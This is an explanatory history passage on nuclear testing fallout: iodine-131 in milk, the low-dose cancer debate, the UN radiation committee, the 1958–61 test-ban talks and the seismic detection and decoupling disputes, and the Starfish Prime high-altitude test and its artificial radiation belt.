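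Routine milk sampling came later. *Iodine-131 and Strontium-90 in Man* reports that the Public Health Service began sampling in five milk-producing areas in 1957, had 12 stations by 1959 and eventually ran more than 60. The stations detected no iodine-131 from 1959 until August 1961. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing that September, iodine-131 appeared in milk across the country.

Two checks confirmed that milk was the main route. The congressional hearing record *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* includes a comparison of milk and air in Phoenix in October 1961. An infant there would have taken in about 60 picocuries a day from milk and about 4 from air. In a separate, very small study, six adults who drank milk averaged 57 picocuries in their thyroids, while three who did not averaged about 4.

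The highest readings in 1962 followed the American Sedan test, a 100 kt explosion in Nevada on 6 July that sent fallout into Utah. Robert Pendleton, who sampled farms there, found the most iodine-131 where cows ate fresh alfalfa or grazed on wet meadows, and little where they ate feed stored before the fallout arrived. *Meteorological Processes in the Transport of Weapon Radioiodine* identified 11 incidents between September 1961 and January 1963 in which milk at a sampling station exceeded 300 picocuries per litre.

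*Protection Against I-131 in Utah* (Thompson, Winn and Thatcher, 1964), written by three Utah health officials, explains that they and the dairy industry could give the iodine time to decay by moving cows to stored feed or turning contaminated milk into cheese and other products. But fresh milk could reach consumers within 24 hours, often before the laboratory had a result. July's fallout added about 25,000 picocuries to the cumulative total in Salt Lake City's milk. At one ranch, the total reached about 800,000 picocuries.

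The Federal Radiation Council's guide for the average infant in a population was 500 millirem a year to the thyroid. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and for fallout one roentgen is roughly 1,000 millirem. The council calculated that an intake of 80 picocuries a day would deliver that dose. By the same calculation, an infant who drank a litre a day of that ranch's milk would have received nearly 14,000 millirem, and the average infant at the worst station would have received about 650 millirem, which was still over the guide.

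The council replied that the guide was meant for normal peacetime uses of nuclear energy, and that far higher doses would not cause a detectable rise in thyroid cancer. In September 1962 it advised that restricting milk might do more harm than good.

The milk network filled a gap, but it began after most of the atmospheric tests in Nevada. In 1962 the council estimated that during periods of testing, earlier tests had given infants a thyroid dose of 100 to 200 millirem a year, and the average person about a tenth of that. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the Nevada tests had given Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rad, or 2,000 millirem. By the council's estimate, the average person would have received less than a tenth of that over the whole of the 1950s.

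### The dispute over low doses

By the late 1950s scientists agreed that large doses of radiation caused leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissues. Many thought that doses below a threshold, perhaps around 50 roentgens, did not cause it. If they were right, worldwide fallout caused no leukaemia.

Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged this in *Science* in May 1957. He compared survivors of the atomic bombings, patients who had received X-rays for a spinal disease, children who had received radiation to the thymus gland, and radiologists. The risk was similar in each group, at about two extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for each rad of radiation. Lewis suggested that radiation caused leukaemia by damaging genes in body cells. Experiments had found no threshold for genetic mutations down to 25 roentgens, so he saw no reason to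 expect one for leukaemia.

His critics pointed out that nearly all the reliable human evidence came from doses above 100 roentgens, often received at once. Fallout exposed people to much smaller doses, spread over decades. Mouse experiments later supported part of this objection by showing that radiation delivered slowly caused only about a sixth as many mutations as the same dose given quickly, but they did not establish a threshold.

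Linus Pauling, a chemist and Nobel laureate, used Lewis's work to estimate deaths from fallout. In 1958 he also argued that carbon-14 would eventually do more genetic damage than strontium-90 and the other fission products. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made a similar case that year in response to American claims about clean weapons. He estimated that each megaton would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people, mostly through carbon-14.

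Libby and the physicist Edward Teller, another hydrogen bomb designer, answered by comparing fallout to familiar risks. Libby said fallout added much less radiation than people accepted when they moved to a higher altitude, where cosmic rays are stronger. He also argued that the risk was small compared with the danger of falling behind in weapons. Teller and his colleague Albert Latter compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. Teller suggested, with little evidence, that small doses might even be beneficial.

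The government later accepted much of Pauling's argument about carbon-14. The Federal Radiation Council's *Health Implications of Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Testing through 1961* (1962) estimated that fission products from past tests would cause about 1,000 severe inherited defects in the United States over all future generations, and that carbon-14 would cause about 2,000. Applying the council's multipliers for the rest of the world gives 10,000 and 40,000.

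The carbon-14 figure comes to about 120 cases per megaton for the roughly 325 Mt of testing up to 1961, far below Sakharov's 10,000. The council, however, counted only severe physical and mental defects and assumed that the population would not grow, while Sakharov included cancers and lowered resistance to disease and expected a much larger future population. The council acknowledged that milder genetic damage was probably more common than the defects it had counted, but considered the evidence too poor to estimate it.

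Some of the public argument was confused about the difference between local and worldwide fallout. In 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain's coming tests would be high air bursts and would not involve heavy fallout. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this could be true only of local fallout, because exploding a bomb at high altitude increases the share of fallout that spreads worldwide.

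### A worked example

The council's leukaemia estimate shows how Libby and Pauling could describe the same dose so differently. The council assumed that the average American would receive 175 millirem to the bone marrow over 70 years from all tests up to 1961. Natural radiation would deliver 7,000 millirem over the same period.

Leukaemia killed about 12,000 Americans a year, or 840,000 over 70 years. The council took natural radiation to be responsible for up to a tenth of these deaths, or 84,000. If risk is proportional to dose, the number caused by fallout is

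84,000 × (175 ÷ 7,000) = 2,100

The United States had about 180 million people, so each person's lifetime risk was about 1 in 86,000. Few people would change their habits to avoid a risk of that size. The council multiplied the US figure by roughly ten to estimate the worldwide toll, which gives 21,000 deaths, or 300 a year.

Statisticians could not have detected these deaths, because in the United States there would have been about 30 a year among 12,000 other deaths from leukaemia. If radiation causes leukaemia only above a threshold dose, and the dose from fallout was below it, the correct number is zero. In mice, radiation delivered slowly was only a sixth as effective at causing mutations as radiation delivered quickly. If the same is true for leukaemia in people, the worldwide total falls to 3,500. For this reason, the council thought its upper figure was probably too high.

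Finding the true risk per unit of dose would not have ended the argument. Teller and Libby thought national defence justified a risk to each person that was far below the risks of everyday life. Pauling and Sakharov thought governments should answer for the total number of victims, most of whom lived in other countries or had not yet been born.

### The United Nations committee

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific committee on radiation, now known as UNSCEAR, in 1955. Its 15 member countries included the three testing powers, so its findings had more authority than the AEC's or Pauling's. The committee finished its first report in June 1958, and the Secretary-General distributed it on 10 August, according to a United Nations (1958) note.

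The committee described fallout as a new and largely unknown hazard that the people exposed could not control. It concluded that any reduction in exposure, including an end to contamination from nuclear explosions, would benefit health, but it left the decision to governments.

The United Nations working paper *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), released with the report, shows how much guesswork the numbers required. It lists 16 steps between the injection of strontium-90 into the stratosphere and the dose to bone marrow, including assumptions about where fallout lands, how weathering affects it, how much passes through the food chain and how large the marrow cavities inside bones are. It uses Libby's removal rate of 10 per cent a year and assumes that fallout where people lived was twice the global average.

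Assuming there is no dose below which radiation is harmless, the paper estimated that each year of testing would eventually cause between 365 and 4,920 cases of leukaemia worldwide. The low figure was based on everyone getting their calcium from milk and on testing just heavy enough to keep fallout at its then-current rate. The high figure was based on a rice diet and testing at the average rate of 1954 to 1958. Rice eaters received about six times the dose of milk drinkers, because cows filter out much of the strontium before it reaches their milk. By the same method, the paper estimated that a year of natural radiation caused 6,800 cases.

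The paper presented these as numbers that nobody could rule out, not as likely results. The committee had no time to study the paper before its June meeting and did not formally endorse it.

The second report, UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1962), appeared in August 1962, during another heavy year of testing. The committee was more direct this time, saying that there was no effective way to prevent harm from worldwide contamination and that a final end to nuclear tests would benefit present and future generations. Neither report contradicted an official forecast as the stratospheric measurements had. But the committee, whose members included American, British and Soviet scientists, had now publicly rejected the idea that fallout was harmless.

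### Later estimates

In 2000 the committee estimated that the average worldwide dose from fallout had peaked in 1963 at just over 0.1 millisievert (10 millirem) a year and had since fallen to about 0.005 millisievert. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year.

Estimates of the harm have grown. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 study by two US health agencies that tentatively concluded that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. In 1962 the council put the upper limit at about 2,800 cases of leukaemia and bone cancer, but it gave no figures for other cancers. The 2001 estimate depends on assumptions about low doses, and the National Research Council, which reviewed a draft, described the study as a limited evaluation.

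Researchers are still working out where the fallout went. In 2023 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues used modern reconstructions of past weather to map fallout from Trinity and 93 atmospheric tests in Nevada. They calculated that debris from Trinity reached 46 states within ten days. Their maps show what landed on the ground, so estimating people's doses would also require information about milk, diet and shelter.

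The St. Louis teeth may also provide new evidence. The original survey collected about 320,000 teeth but did not track the donors' health. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, reports that Washington University later found about 100,000 unused teeth in storage and donated them to a research group. Researchers are now using them to study the health of the donors, who are in their sixties and seventies.

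## Why did testing stop in 1958, and how did new test data then delay a ban?

By 1958 fear of fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular across much of the world. On 31 March, days after finishing its largest test series to date, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Burr and Montford write that the announcement put Washington under great political pressure.

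In April, Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee concluded that a lasting halt would greatly benefit the United States if it began soon after that year's American tests, because the halt would preserve a technical lead the country could not otherwise keep. In 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had cited the same lead as a reason to oppose a moratorium.

The AEC and the Defense Department wanted to keep testing until a treaty took effect. According to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, the State Department made most of the case for stopping sooner. Its officials wanted to satisfy public opinion and give the talks a good start. The administration considered halting only atmospheric tests but decided the public would not understand this. It limited the pause to one year, which partly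 placated the AEC and the Defense Department.

On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year, starting when negotiations opened on 31 October. That left time for Operation Hardtack II in Nevada, which the Defense Nuclear Agency lists as 19 weapons tests and 18 safety experiments between 12 September and 30 October.

Khrushchev complained that a one-year pause was meaningless, since preparing the next series of tests took a year anyway. He also rejected Eisenhower's condition that any longer halt depend on progress towards wider disarmament. But he agreed to negotiate, and after a few more tests in November the Soviet Union, which had wanted a halt without inspectors all along, stopped too.

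Macmillan issued a statement similar to Eisenhower's at almost the same time. Britain had tested as late as September, and a July agreement with the United States on sharing weapons information had reduced its need for further tests.

### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower had refused to open political talks until scientists from both sides agreed on how to monitor a ban. The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Western team came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

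Underground tests were the hardest problem. Seismometers can pick up an explosion from far away, but they also record thousands of earthquakes. To tell the two apart, the experts relied mainly on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. A clear pull therefore points to an earthquake. The method works only if the first movement stands out from the ground's constant trembling, and the experts assumed it had to be twice as large.

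They proposed a network of about 170 control posts and, according to Burr and Montford, expected it to detect atmospheric tests down to 1 kt and 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kt. They also estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like explosions of about 5 kt or more. Inspectors might have to visit the sites.

The experts based their underground estimates chiefly on one test, Rainier, a 1.7 kt explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 19 September 1957. It was the only underground nuclear test with useful seismic records, although they also had some data from conventional explosives. They had no data on high-altitude tests and made no recommendation for them. Jacobson and Stein suspect that hopes for an agreement made the American scientists less careful than they should have been about the limits of their evidence.

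### Weaker signals than expected

Two of the October explosions in Nevada, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (then listed at 19 kt, later at 22 kt), gave seismologists better data. On 30 December James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, presented the results to senior officials. The largest seismic signals were about 60 per cent of the expected size, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The first movement of the ground was also harder to see at long distances. Government seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about 5 kt explosions applied more closely to 20 kt explosions.

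The original error came largely from the choice of stations. Seven stations had recorded Rainier, and analysts had averaged their readings to get a magnitude of 4.25. They had ignored three others at similar distances that recorded nothing. When Logan and Blanca went off, the same seven stations gave higher readings than the average of a larger group of 17. Correcting for this reduced Rainier's magnitude to 4.06. Each whole step on the magnitude scale is a tenfold change in the size of the signal, so the correction means a signal

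10^(4.06 − 4.25) ≈ 0.65

times as large as the experts had thought.

Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so a weaker signal from a given explosion meant that more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. Analysts also began requiring the first movement to be three times as large as the background trembling, rather than twice as large, which left more earthquakes unidentified.

Killian set up a panel of seismologists and other specialists under Lloyd Berkner, a science administrator, to see whether better equipment could make up the loss. Jacobson and Stein give these estimates of how many earthquakes a year the network would fail to distinguish from explosions of 5 kt or more:

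| Estimate | Unidentified earthquakes a year, worldwide |
|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 |
| American paper for the Geneva talks, January 1959 | 200–1,000 |
| Carl Romney, Air Force seismologist, January 1959 | 700–3,000 |
| Berkner panel, original equipment, March 1959 | 1,500 |
| Berkner panel, improved equipment, March 1959 | 300 |

To reduce the number to 300, the panel proposed putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10 and using clues besides the first movement. It also called for about $53 million of research over two years. Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Defense Department funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

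The link between test results and policy is unusually well documented in this case. The officials at the December meeting agreed that they had to reopen the question of underground tests because of the data. The AEC had already proposed negotiating a ban on atmospheric tests first and leaving underground and space tests for later.

The result may have been within the range the experts should have expected. The correction to Rainier's magnitude was only 0.19, and the margin of error was 0.4 either way. Soviet scientists made this point in *Pravda*, and the American scientists who first briefed the Western negotiators had also thought the change was within experimental error. In April 1960 Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised the American government on detection, told Congress that the uncertainty about how often small earthquakes happened was considerably larger than the change caused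 by the new data. He thought Americans had probably overemphasised the change. Burr and Montford go further and say the Americans were wrong to conclude that the experts had badly understated the problem.

### The effect on the talks

By one account, Eisenhower "blew his stack" when he heard about the new data, but he decided that his government had to tell the truth about it. Secrecy would probably have failed anyway, because many seismic records were public and opponents of a ban could have leaked the rest. The American delegation presented the findings in Geneva on 5 January 1959. On 22 January, Macmillan told Parliament that the findings cast doubt on the system's ability to detect small underground explosions (Hansard, 1959).

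Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, refused to discuss the data and accused the West of wanting ten times as many inspections. He had grounds for concern, because the West's draft required an inspection of every unidentified event of 5 kt or more. By the Berkner panel's figures, the number of required inspections worldwide would have risen from at most 100 a year to about 1,500. By Romney's figures, 100 to 600 of the unidentified events would have been in the Soviet Union and mainland China.

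The conference had adopted four treaty articles in its first 28 meetings. It adopted none in the next 43, then hurriedly adopted three on the last day before its Easter recess. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered". The data were only part of the problem, because the two sides were also deadlocked over who would staff the control posts and whether Moscow could veto an inspection.

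Two weeks after presenting the data, the United States dropped its demand that a ban depend on wider disarmament. The AEC and the Pentagon had insisted on that condition. Jacobson and Stein suggest that both gave it up with little resistance because they no longer expected an adequate treaty.

### Decoupling

Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, believed that continued testing would mainly benefit the West and that the Soviet Union might well cheat on a ban. After the Conference of Experts, he asked scientists at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to look for ways to hide a test. They considered exploding a bomb inside a mountain, in a giant porous shell, or in a container that would expand like a lung. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, found a more convincing method, setting off the bomb in a very large underground cavity.

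An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls, so the pressure is lower. If the cavity is big enough, the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of 300. If the signal is proportional to the yield, a 300 kt explosion would look like a 1 kt explosion.

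Under Latter's theory, hiding a 10 kt explosion would take a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, which would mean removing about 24 million cubic feet of rock. If the volume has to increase in proportion to the yield, hiding 300 kt would take a cavity about 1,100 feet across.

Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, had told the Conference of Experts that a cavity would not muffle an explosion. When Latter presented his theory to the president's science advisers in January 1959, Bethe accepted it, and he later estimated that the factor could be as high as 700. He helped present the theory to Soviet scientists in autumn 1959, though he felt "deeply embarrassed" at implying that their government would cheat on such a scale.

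The government kept the theory secret until December 1959, partly to avoid showing the Soviet Union how to evade a ban. The Berkner panel's published findings mentioned only a reduction by "a factor of ten or more". For most of the year, the public therefore argued about the October data, while many of the officials and scientists who doubted that a ban could be policed worried more about decoupling.

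Between December 1959 and March 1960, American scientists tested the theory in Project Cowboy by setting off conventional explosives underground. The results substantially confirmed Latter's calculations, as smaller British experiments with TNT had. But the charges were tiny compared with a nuclear bomb, and the experiments did not show that a country could secretly dig a large enough cavity.

The proposed network really was vulnerable to decoupling. Both supporters and opponents of a ban accepted the physics, and Bethe estimated that detecting a decoupled 20 kt explosion would take about 600 control posts in the Soviet Union alone, even with better instruments. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet scientists also came to accept the theory but denied that it would work in practice, whereas Barth says they rejected it as speculation.

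The objection also suited opponents of a ban. Teller had looked for a way to defeat the network because he already opposed a ban, and he did not believe that any control system could rule out cheating. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that how much decoupling mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treat any remaining risk as unacceptable.

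The two readings are compatible, because the theory showed that the network could miss some tests, but not that the Soviet Union would bother to hide them or gain much by doing so. At congressional hearings in April 1960, Teller and Bethe agreed that the network was adequate for ordinary underground explosions only above about 19 kt. They still disagreed about a ban, because Teller expected more from small nuclear weapons and less from improvements in detection than Bethe did.

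### Two readings of the same data

Soviet scientists finally agreed to discuss the October data in November 1959. The two delegations met 21 times and fitted different formulas to the same explosions. With *M* for seismic magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons, they were:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a 1 kt explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1 kt explosion, while the Soviet scientists put the number at 3,000. The formulas converge as the yield rises and give the same magnitude at about 45 kt, so the dispute was about small tests.

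The Soviet scientists had left out readings they considered unreliable, including all those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where they said magnitudes were hard to measure. The Americans used every reading. The Soviet side also objected that the American seismometers did not meet the specifications agreed in 1958, whose English and Russian texts turned out to differ. The Americans built an instrument to the specifications as the Soviet side understood them and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of their own. Within eight hours, a small earthquake showed that the American design was better at picking up the first movement, but the Soviet delegation did not change its position.

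Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. He saw no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists were arguing in bad faith, or that the Americans had instructions to disagree with them. The data were uncertain enough to support more than one interpretation.

### The threshold proposal

The pause had meanwhile continued beyond its original year. On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. Khrushchev repeated that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. In practice the United States could not resume testing on a large scale, because the administration had requested no money for tests in that year's budget.

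On 11 February 1960 the American delegation tried to get around the technical dispute by proposing to ban only the tests it thought a control system could detect. These were tests in the atmosphere, under water, in space as far out as controls could reach, and underground above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. That magnitude corresponds to about 13 kt on the American formula and 7 kt on the Soviet one. Research would then aim to lower the threshold. The United States estimated that the plan would require about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union.

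On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that all three countries also refrain from smaller underground tests while their scientists worked on detection. John McCone, who now chaired the AEC, urged Eisenhower to refuse, but James Douglas, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that having international inspectors inside the Soviet Union would be worth more than further tests. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, added that a freeze would favour the United States because it was ahead. Eisenhower sided with Douglas and Dulles, and on 29 March he and Macmillan offered a voluntary moratorium on the smaller tests.

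By May three questions remained: how many inspections to allow, how long the moratorium should last, and what would happen when it ended. In informal talks, Soviet delegates had mentioned only two or three inspections a year. Richard Latter, also of RAND, told Congress in April that the number of inspections needed depended heavily on the network of control posts. He calculated that 16 inspections a year would be needed with 21 posts in the Soviet Union, but only six with 25 posts.

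The three leaders planned to discuss the remaining issues at a summit in Paris on 16 May. But on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. Khrushchev refused to continue in Paris unless Eisenhower condemned the flights and punished those responsible, and the meeting collapsed.

The summit might have produced a treaty, but the Senate might not have approved it. The April hearings had convinced several members of Congress that inspectors would almost never find proof of a hidden test. On 27 May, two weeks after Soviet scientists had described their plans for detection research, Tsarapkin announced that the Soviet Union would do none of its own. The conference adopted only one more piece of treaty text, an annex on privileges and immunities.

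### The end of the moratorium

The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Its government blamed tension over Germany and French nuclear tests, which had begun in February 1960, and said it had designs for bombs of 20 to 100 megatons. The dispute over seismic data had helped to prevent a treaty that might have kept the Soviet Union from testing, but there is no sign that the dispute prompted its decision to resume.

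Experts estimated that the Soviet test series had taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or longer. Preparations may therefore have begun soon after the Paris summit failed, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States responded with a small underground series because it was not ready for major tests. The Geneva conference ended on 29 January 1962, with its members still divided over how to police a ban on underground tests.

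## What did Starfish Prime do that its planners had not expected?

Starfish Prime was the most powerful of several nuclear explosions that the United States set off in space and the upper atmosphere in 1962. It was an effects test, the kind Kennedy had ranked as the most important in that year's programme. It created an artificial radiation belt, a shell of electrons held around the Earth by its magnetic field. The planners knew that an explosion in space could create such a belt, but they did not expect it to be so intense, to last for years or to disable satellites.

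### What the 1958 tests had shown

In August 1958, shortly before the moratorium, the United States exploded two megaton-range bombs high above Johnston Island, an atoll about 750 nautical miles south-west of Hawaii. Teak went off at 77 km and Orange at 43 km. Planners had moved both tests from Bikini because the flash could burn the eyes of people looking at it from far away, according to William Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing by the United States* (1985). Ogle had been a senior scientist in the Bravo task force and was scientific deputy to the commander of the 1962 Pacific tests.

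Teak and Orange disrupted radio across the Pacific. On Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, nobody could pick up medium-wave stations at night for about five days after Teak, according to *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976) by Herman Hoerlin, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who worked on the tests. Hoerlin reports that Teak also trapped some electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, but only about a ten-millionth of those it released.

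Later that month the United States began Operation Argus, a secret experiment to create an artificial radiation belt on purpose. The idea came from Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at Livermore who was trying to control nuclear fusion by holding very hot gas inside a magnetic field. In October 1957 he suggested that the Earth's own field could hold electrons from a nuclear explosion in the same way. A few months later James Van Allen, a physicist at the University of Iowa, discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts, now called the Van Allen belts.

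In the Argus tests, a ship in the South Atlantic launched three nuclear devices of 1 to 2 kilotons, which exploded at altitudes of about 200 to 540 km. The satellite Explorer IV detected a new shell of electrons after each explosion. The shells were only 90 to 150 km thick and lasted for weeks. The government published the results a year later, and Hoerlin knew of no serious complaints about them.

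### The forecast

No country had yet exploded a megaton bomb in space, so the forecasters had to extrapolate. In spring 1962 the AEC asked Conrad Longmire, a Los Alamos physicist, what the planned explosions would do to the natural radiation belts. Longmire expected some electrons and protons from the bomb to enter the inner belt, but Ogle quotes him as saying the disturbance would be "minor, if detectable at all". Longmire added that if scientists could detect it, they would learn something from watching it fade.

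Kennedy gave the public a similar assurance at a press conference that May. He said he knew people were worried about the belt, but "Van Allen says it is not going to affect the belt". In the National Geographic article *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, Gutierrez (2021) quotes the remark and concludes that Van Allen was wrong.

That verdict needs qualifying, because the explosion could have affected the belts in two ways, by knocking natural particles out or by adding new ones. Wilmot Hess, a NASA physicist, writes in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts* that some European scientists expected serious damage to the natural belts, while most American specialists thought the main change would be the new electrons. Measurements of the natural protons showed no large change. The number of energetic protons at 400 km altitude temporarily rose about fivefold, but moving a few per cent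 of the protons down from higher altitudes would have been enough to cause this.

The Americans were therefore largely right about the natural protons, but they underestimated the new electrons. Hess writes that nobody was surprised that an artificial belt formed, since Argus had already produced three. Hoerlin describes the belt's intensity, its long life and the damage to satellites as unexpected.

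The Argus results should have given some warning. Starfish Prime had roughly a thousand times the yield of an Argus device, so if a similar share of its electrons had stayed trapped, its belt would have held hundreds of times as many electrons as an Argus belt. But Teak had released a number of electrons comparable to Starfish Prime's, and almost none of them stayed trapped. A forecaster could therefore get very different answers depending on which 1958 test they used as a guide.

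### The explosion

The first attempt failed on the night of 19 June in Hawaii (20 June GMT), when the Thor rocket carrying the warhead broke up about a minute after launch and the crew destroyed the warhead. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* reports that radioactive debris fell on Johnston Island. Investigators found that dummy warheads mounted on the rocket had disturbed the flow of exhaust gas. Hot gas had weakened the tail until the engine tore loose and flew through the fuel tanks.

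The second attempt, hence the name "Prime", succeeded on 9 July Greenwich time, or 11 p.m. on 8 July in Hawaii. The bomb exploded 400 km above Johnston Island with a yield of 1.4 Mt. Twenty-seven smaller rockets carried instruments to measure the effects.

People in Hawaii had gathered to watch. Greg Spriggs, who saw the explosion as a child from Midway Atoll and later became a weapons scientist, told Gutierrez that the whole sky lit up and "looked like noon". Nobody on the ground felt a shock wave or heard a sound. Particles from the explosion then struck the upper atmosphere and made it glow, as particles do in a natural aurora. Observers saw the glow from as far away as New Zealand.

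The test produced no significant local fallout. The bomb contained material that turned into cadmium-109, a radioactive tracer, so that scientists could follow the debris. Hoerlin reports that tracers from Orange and Starfish Prime stayed in the stratosphere for 14 years. Debris from lower explosions came down much faster.

### How the belt formed

Fission products emit electrons until they become stable. The first electrons appear within about a second, and others follow for minutes or hours. During that time the debris spreads far from the explosion, so it releases electrons over a wide region. Fusion adds few electrons directly, so a pure fusion bomb would make a much weaker radiation belt than a fission bomb of the same yield.

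Hess (1964), in *The Effects of High Altitude Explosions*, divides the motion of a trapped electron into three parts. The electron circles a magnetic field line about a million times a second. It bounces along the line between the northern and southern hemispheres about once a second. It also drifts eastward around the Earth, completing a circuit in about half an hour.

The bouncing happens because the field lines crowd together near the poles, where the field is stronger. As an electron moves into the stronger field, more of its speed goes into circling the line and less into moving along it. Eventually it stops advancing and turns back, at what physicists call its mirror point. If the electron crosses the equator at an angle *α* to the field line, where the field strength is *B*, it turns back where the strength reaches

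*B* ÷ sin² *α*

At an angle of 30 degrees, sin² *α* is one quarter, so the electron turns back where the field is four times as strong as at the equator. At a smaller angle, it travels further down the field line. If its mirror point lies in the dense atmosphere, the electron hits air molecules and is lost. Electrons lost this way caused part of the aurora.

The eastward drift happens because the field weakens with height. An electron's circle is slightly wider on the side further from the Earth, so each turn leaves it a little to the east of where it started. Scientists confirmed the drift after Starfish Prime using radio receivers, which picked up the noise that circling electrons give off. An observatory in Peru, far to the east of Johnston Island, recorded the strongest signal six minutes after the explosion. At Wake Island, which is much closer but to the west, the signal took 25 minutes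 to peak because most of the electrons had to go almost all the way round the Earth to reach it. In Peru a second peak came about 35 minutes after the first, when the electrons passed again. Because the electrons moved at different speeds, they then spread out into a continuous shell.

### Why it was so large and lasted so long

The debris of a nuclear explosion conducts electricity, so it pushes Earth's magnetic field aside as it expands and forms a bubble. The bubble stops growing when the energy of the field it has displaced equals the energy of the debris. Its final radius is therefore proportional to the cube root of the explosion's energy. For a 1 kt Argus explosion, Hess calculates a radius of about 100 km, which fits the thickness of the Argus belts. Starfish Prime, at 1.4 Mt, had 1,400 times the energy. The cube root of 1,400 is about 11, so its bubble should have had a radius of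 about 1,100 km.

The electrons spread much further than the planners had expected. The satellite Ariel 1 found them on field lines that cross the equator more than 25,000 km above the ground. Photographs taken from Christmas Island and an aircraft showed jets of debris shooting straight across the field lines and reaching 2,000 km within three minutes. Hoerlin thinks these jets most likely carried the electrons into the belt. Nobody had seen such jets in the Argus tests, which had little photographic coverage.

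The belt lasted because of its position. On field lines that stay within about 4,500 km of the ground at the equator, electrons escape mainly by colliding with the very thin air, which is a slow process. About 1,900 km above the equator, the average electron survived for around a year. Further out, another process, probably disturbances in the magnetic field, removes electrons within days or weeks. The Argus electrons had entered this outer region because those explosions took place further from the magnetic equator.

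Van Allen later calculated that 15 per cent of the electrons from Starfish Prime remained after five and a half months and 10 per cent after a year. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) reports that early predictions of the radiation belt's life ranged from some months to a few years. Researchers studied its decay with satellite data running to December 1968.

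### Counting the electrons

Hoerlin estimated that the explosion released about 7.5 × 10^26 electrons from fission. Scientists disagreed about how many stayed in the belt. The Injun I satellite team put the number at 10^24 in 1962, while Hess, using data from the communications satellite Telstar, estimated 2 × 10^26, which is 200 times as many. Brown and Gabbe of Bell Laboratories also used Telstar data but got about 7 × 10^25, about a third of Hess's figure.

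Much of the disagreement came from the detectors. Injun I counted mainly high-energy electrons, while Telstar also counted those with lower energies. To convert counts into totals, each team assumed the electrons had the same mix of energies as those that come straight from fission. This was roughly true at a height of 1,000 km. Higher up, more electrons had low energies, so Injun I missed many of them. When Hess compared maps of the belt from the two satellites, he got about 10^25 electrons from Injun I and 10^26 from Telstar.

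Telstar went into orbit the day after the explosion, so it could not measure how many electrons had been there before. Some scientists suspected that some of the electrons it detected at high altitude were natural.

Hoerlin takes 4 × 10^25 as a probable average. The share of electrons that stayed trapped is then

(4 × 10^25) ÷ (7.5 × 10^26) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. That was enough to raise the peak flow to about a billion (10^9) electrons per square centimetre per second. In the natural belts, the flow of electrons with energies above 1.5 MeV rarely exceeds 100,000. The two figures do not cover exactly the same energies, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it.

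### The damaged satellites

Most satellites ran on solar cells, which lose power as electrons damage them. A typical satellite of the time stopped working properly once its cells fell to about 80 per cent of their designed output. For the type of cell on Ariel 1, a joint American and British research satellite, that took about 10^13 electrons per square centimetre. Hess estimates that Ariel 1 spent about a tenth of its time in the most intense part of the belt. At a billion electrons per square centimetre per second there, it would have reached the limit in little more than a day. It began having problems after about four days, which is reasonably close for such a rough calculation.

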